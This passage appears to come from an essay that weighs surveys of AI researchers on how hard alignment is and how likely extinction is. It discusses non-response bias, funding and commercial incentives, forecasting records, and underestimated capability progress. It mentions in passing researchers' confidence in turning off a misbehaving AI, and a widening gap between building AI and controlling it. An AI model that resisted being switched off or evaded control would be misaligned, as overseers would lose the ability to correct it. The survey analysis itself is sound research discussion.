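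Self-selection is another concern, because about 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not reply. Of those who answered, 57% thought alignment harder than other problems, but the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 9%, if none of the non-respondents thought so, to about 94%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but a reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI were less likely to open the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports similar complaints from AI researchers, and notes that some of AI Impacts' money came from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement known for its worries about AI.

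AI Impacts replies that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that it paid people to take part, so that the survey would not attract only those with strong opinions. Respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of extinction, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence that the figure wasn't produced by people already worried about AI, though it doesn't directly test whether they skewed the answers about alignment.

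Commercial interests affect what people say in public more than what they say in anonymous surveys. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's remark that some of the grandest claims about AI may be partly marketing. But a company can also gain by playing down the dangers of its systems. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, although he says he speaks as a private citizen. He has called for a stop to improving algorithms, which would be costly for OpenAI, so his call is hard to explain as advertising. In Severin Field's survey, people in industry were slightly less confident than academics that they could turn off a misbehaving AI, but more inclined to say that others overstate catastrophic risks.

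Expertise in AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025 journal version) cites a study in which AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, gave 0.38%. Neither group's record can settle the question, because human extinction has never happened.

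The researchers surveyed in 2023 underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would improve. They gave AI an even chance of proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals within 22 years, and AI systems were doing so within about three. Their comparison of the two problems may still be about right if they also underestimated how fast methods of control would improve. Otherwise, the gap between building and controlling AI is wider than their answers suggest.
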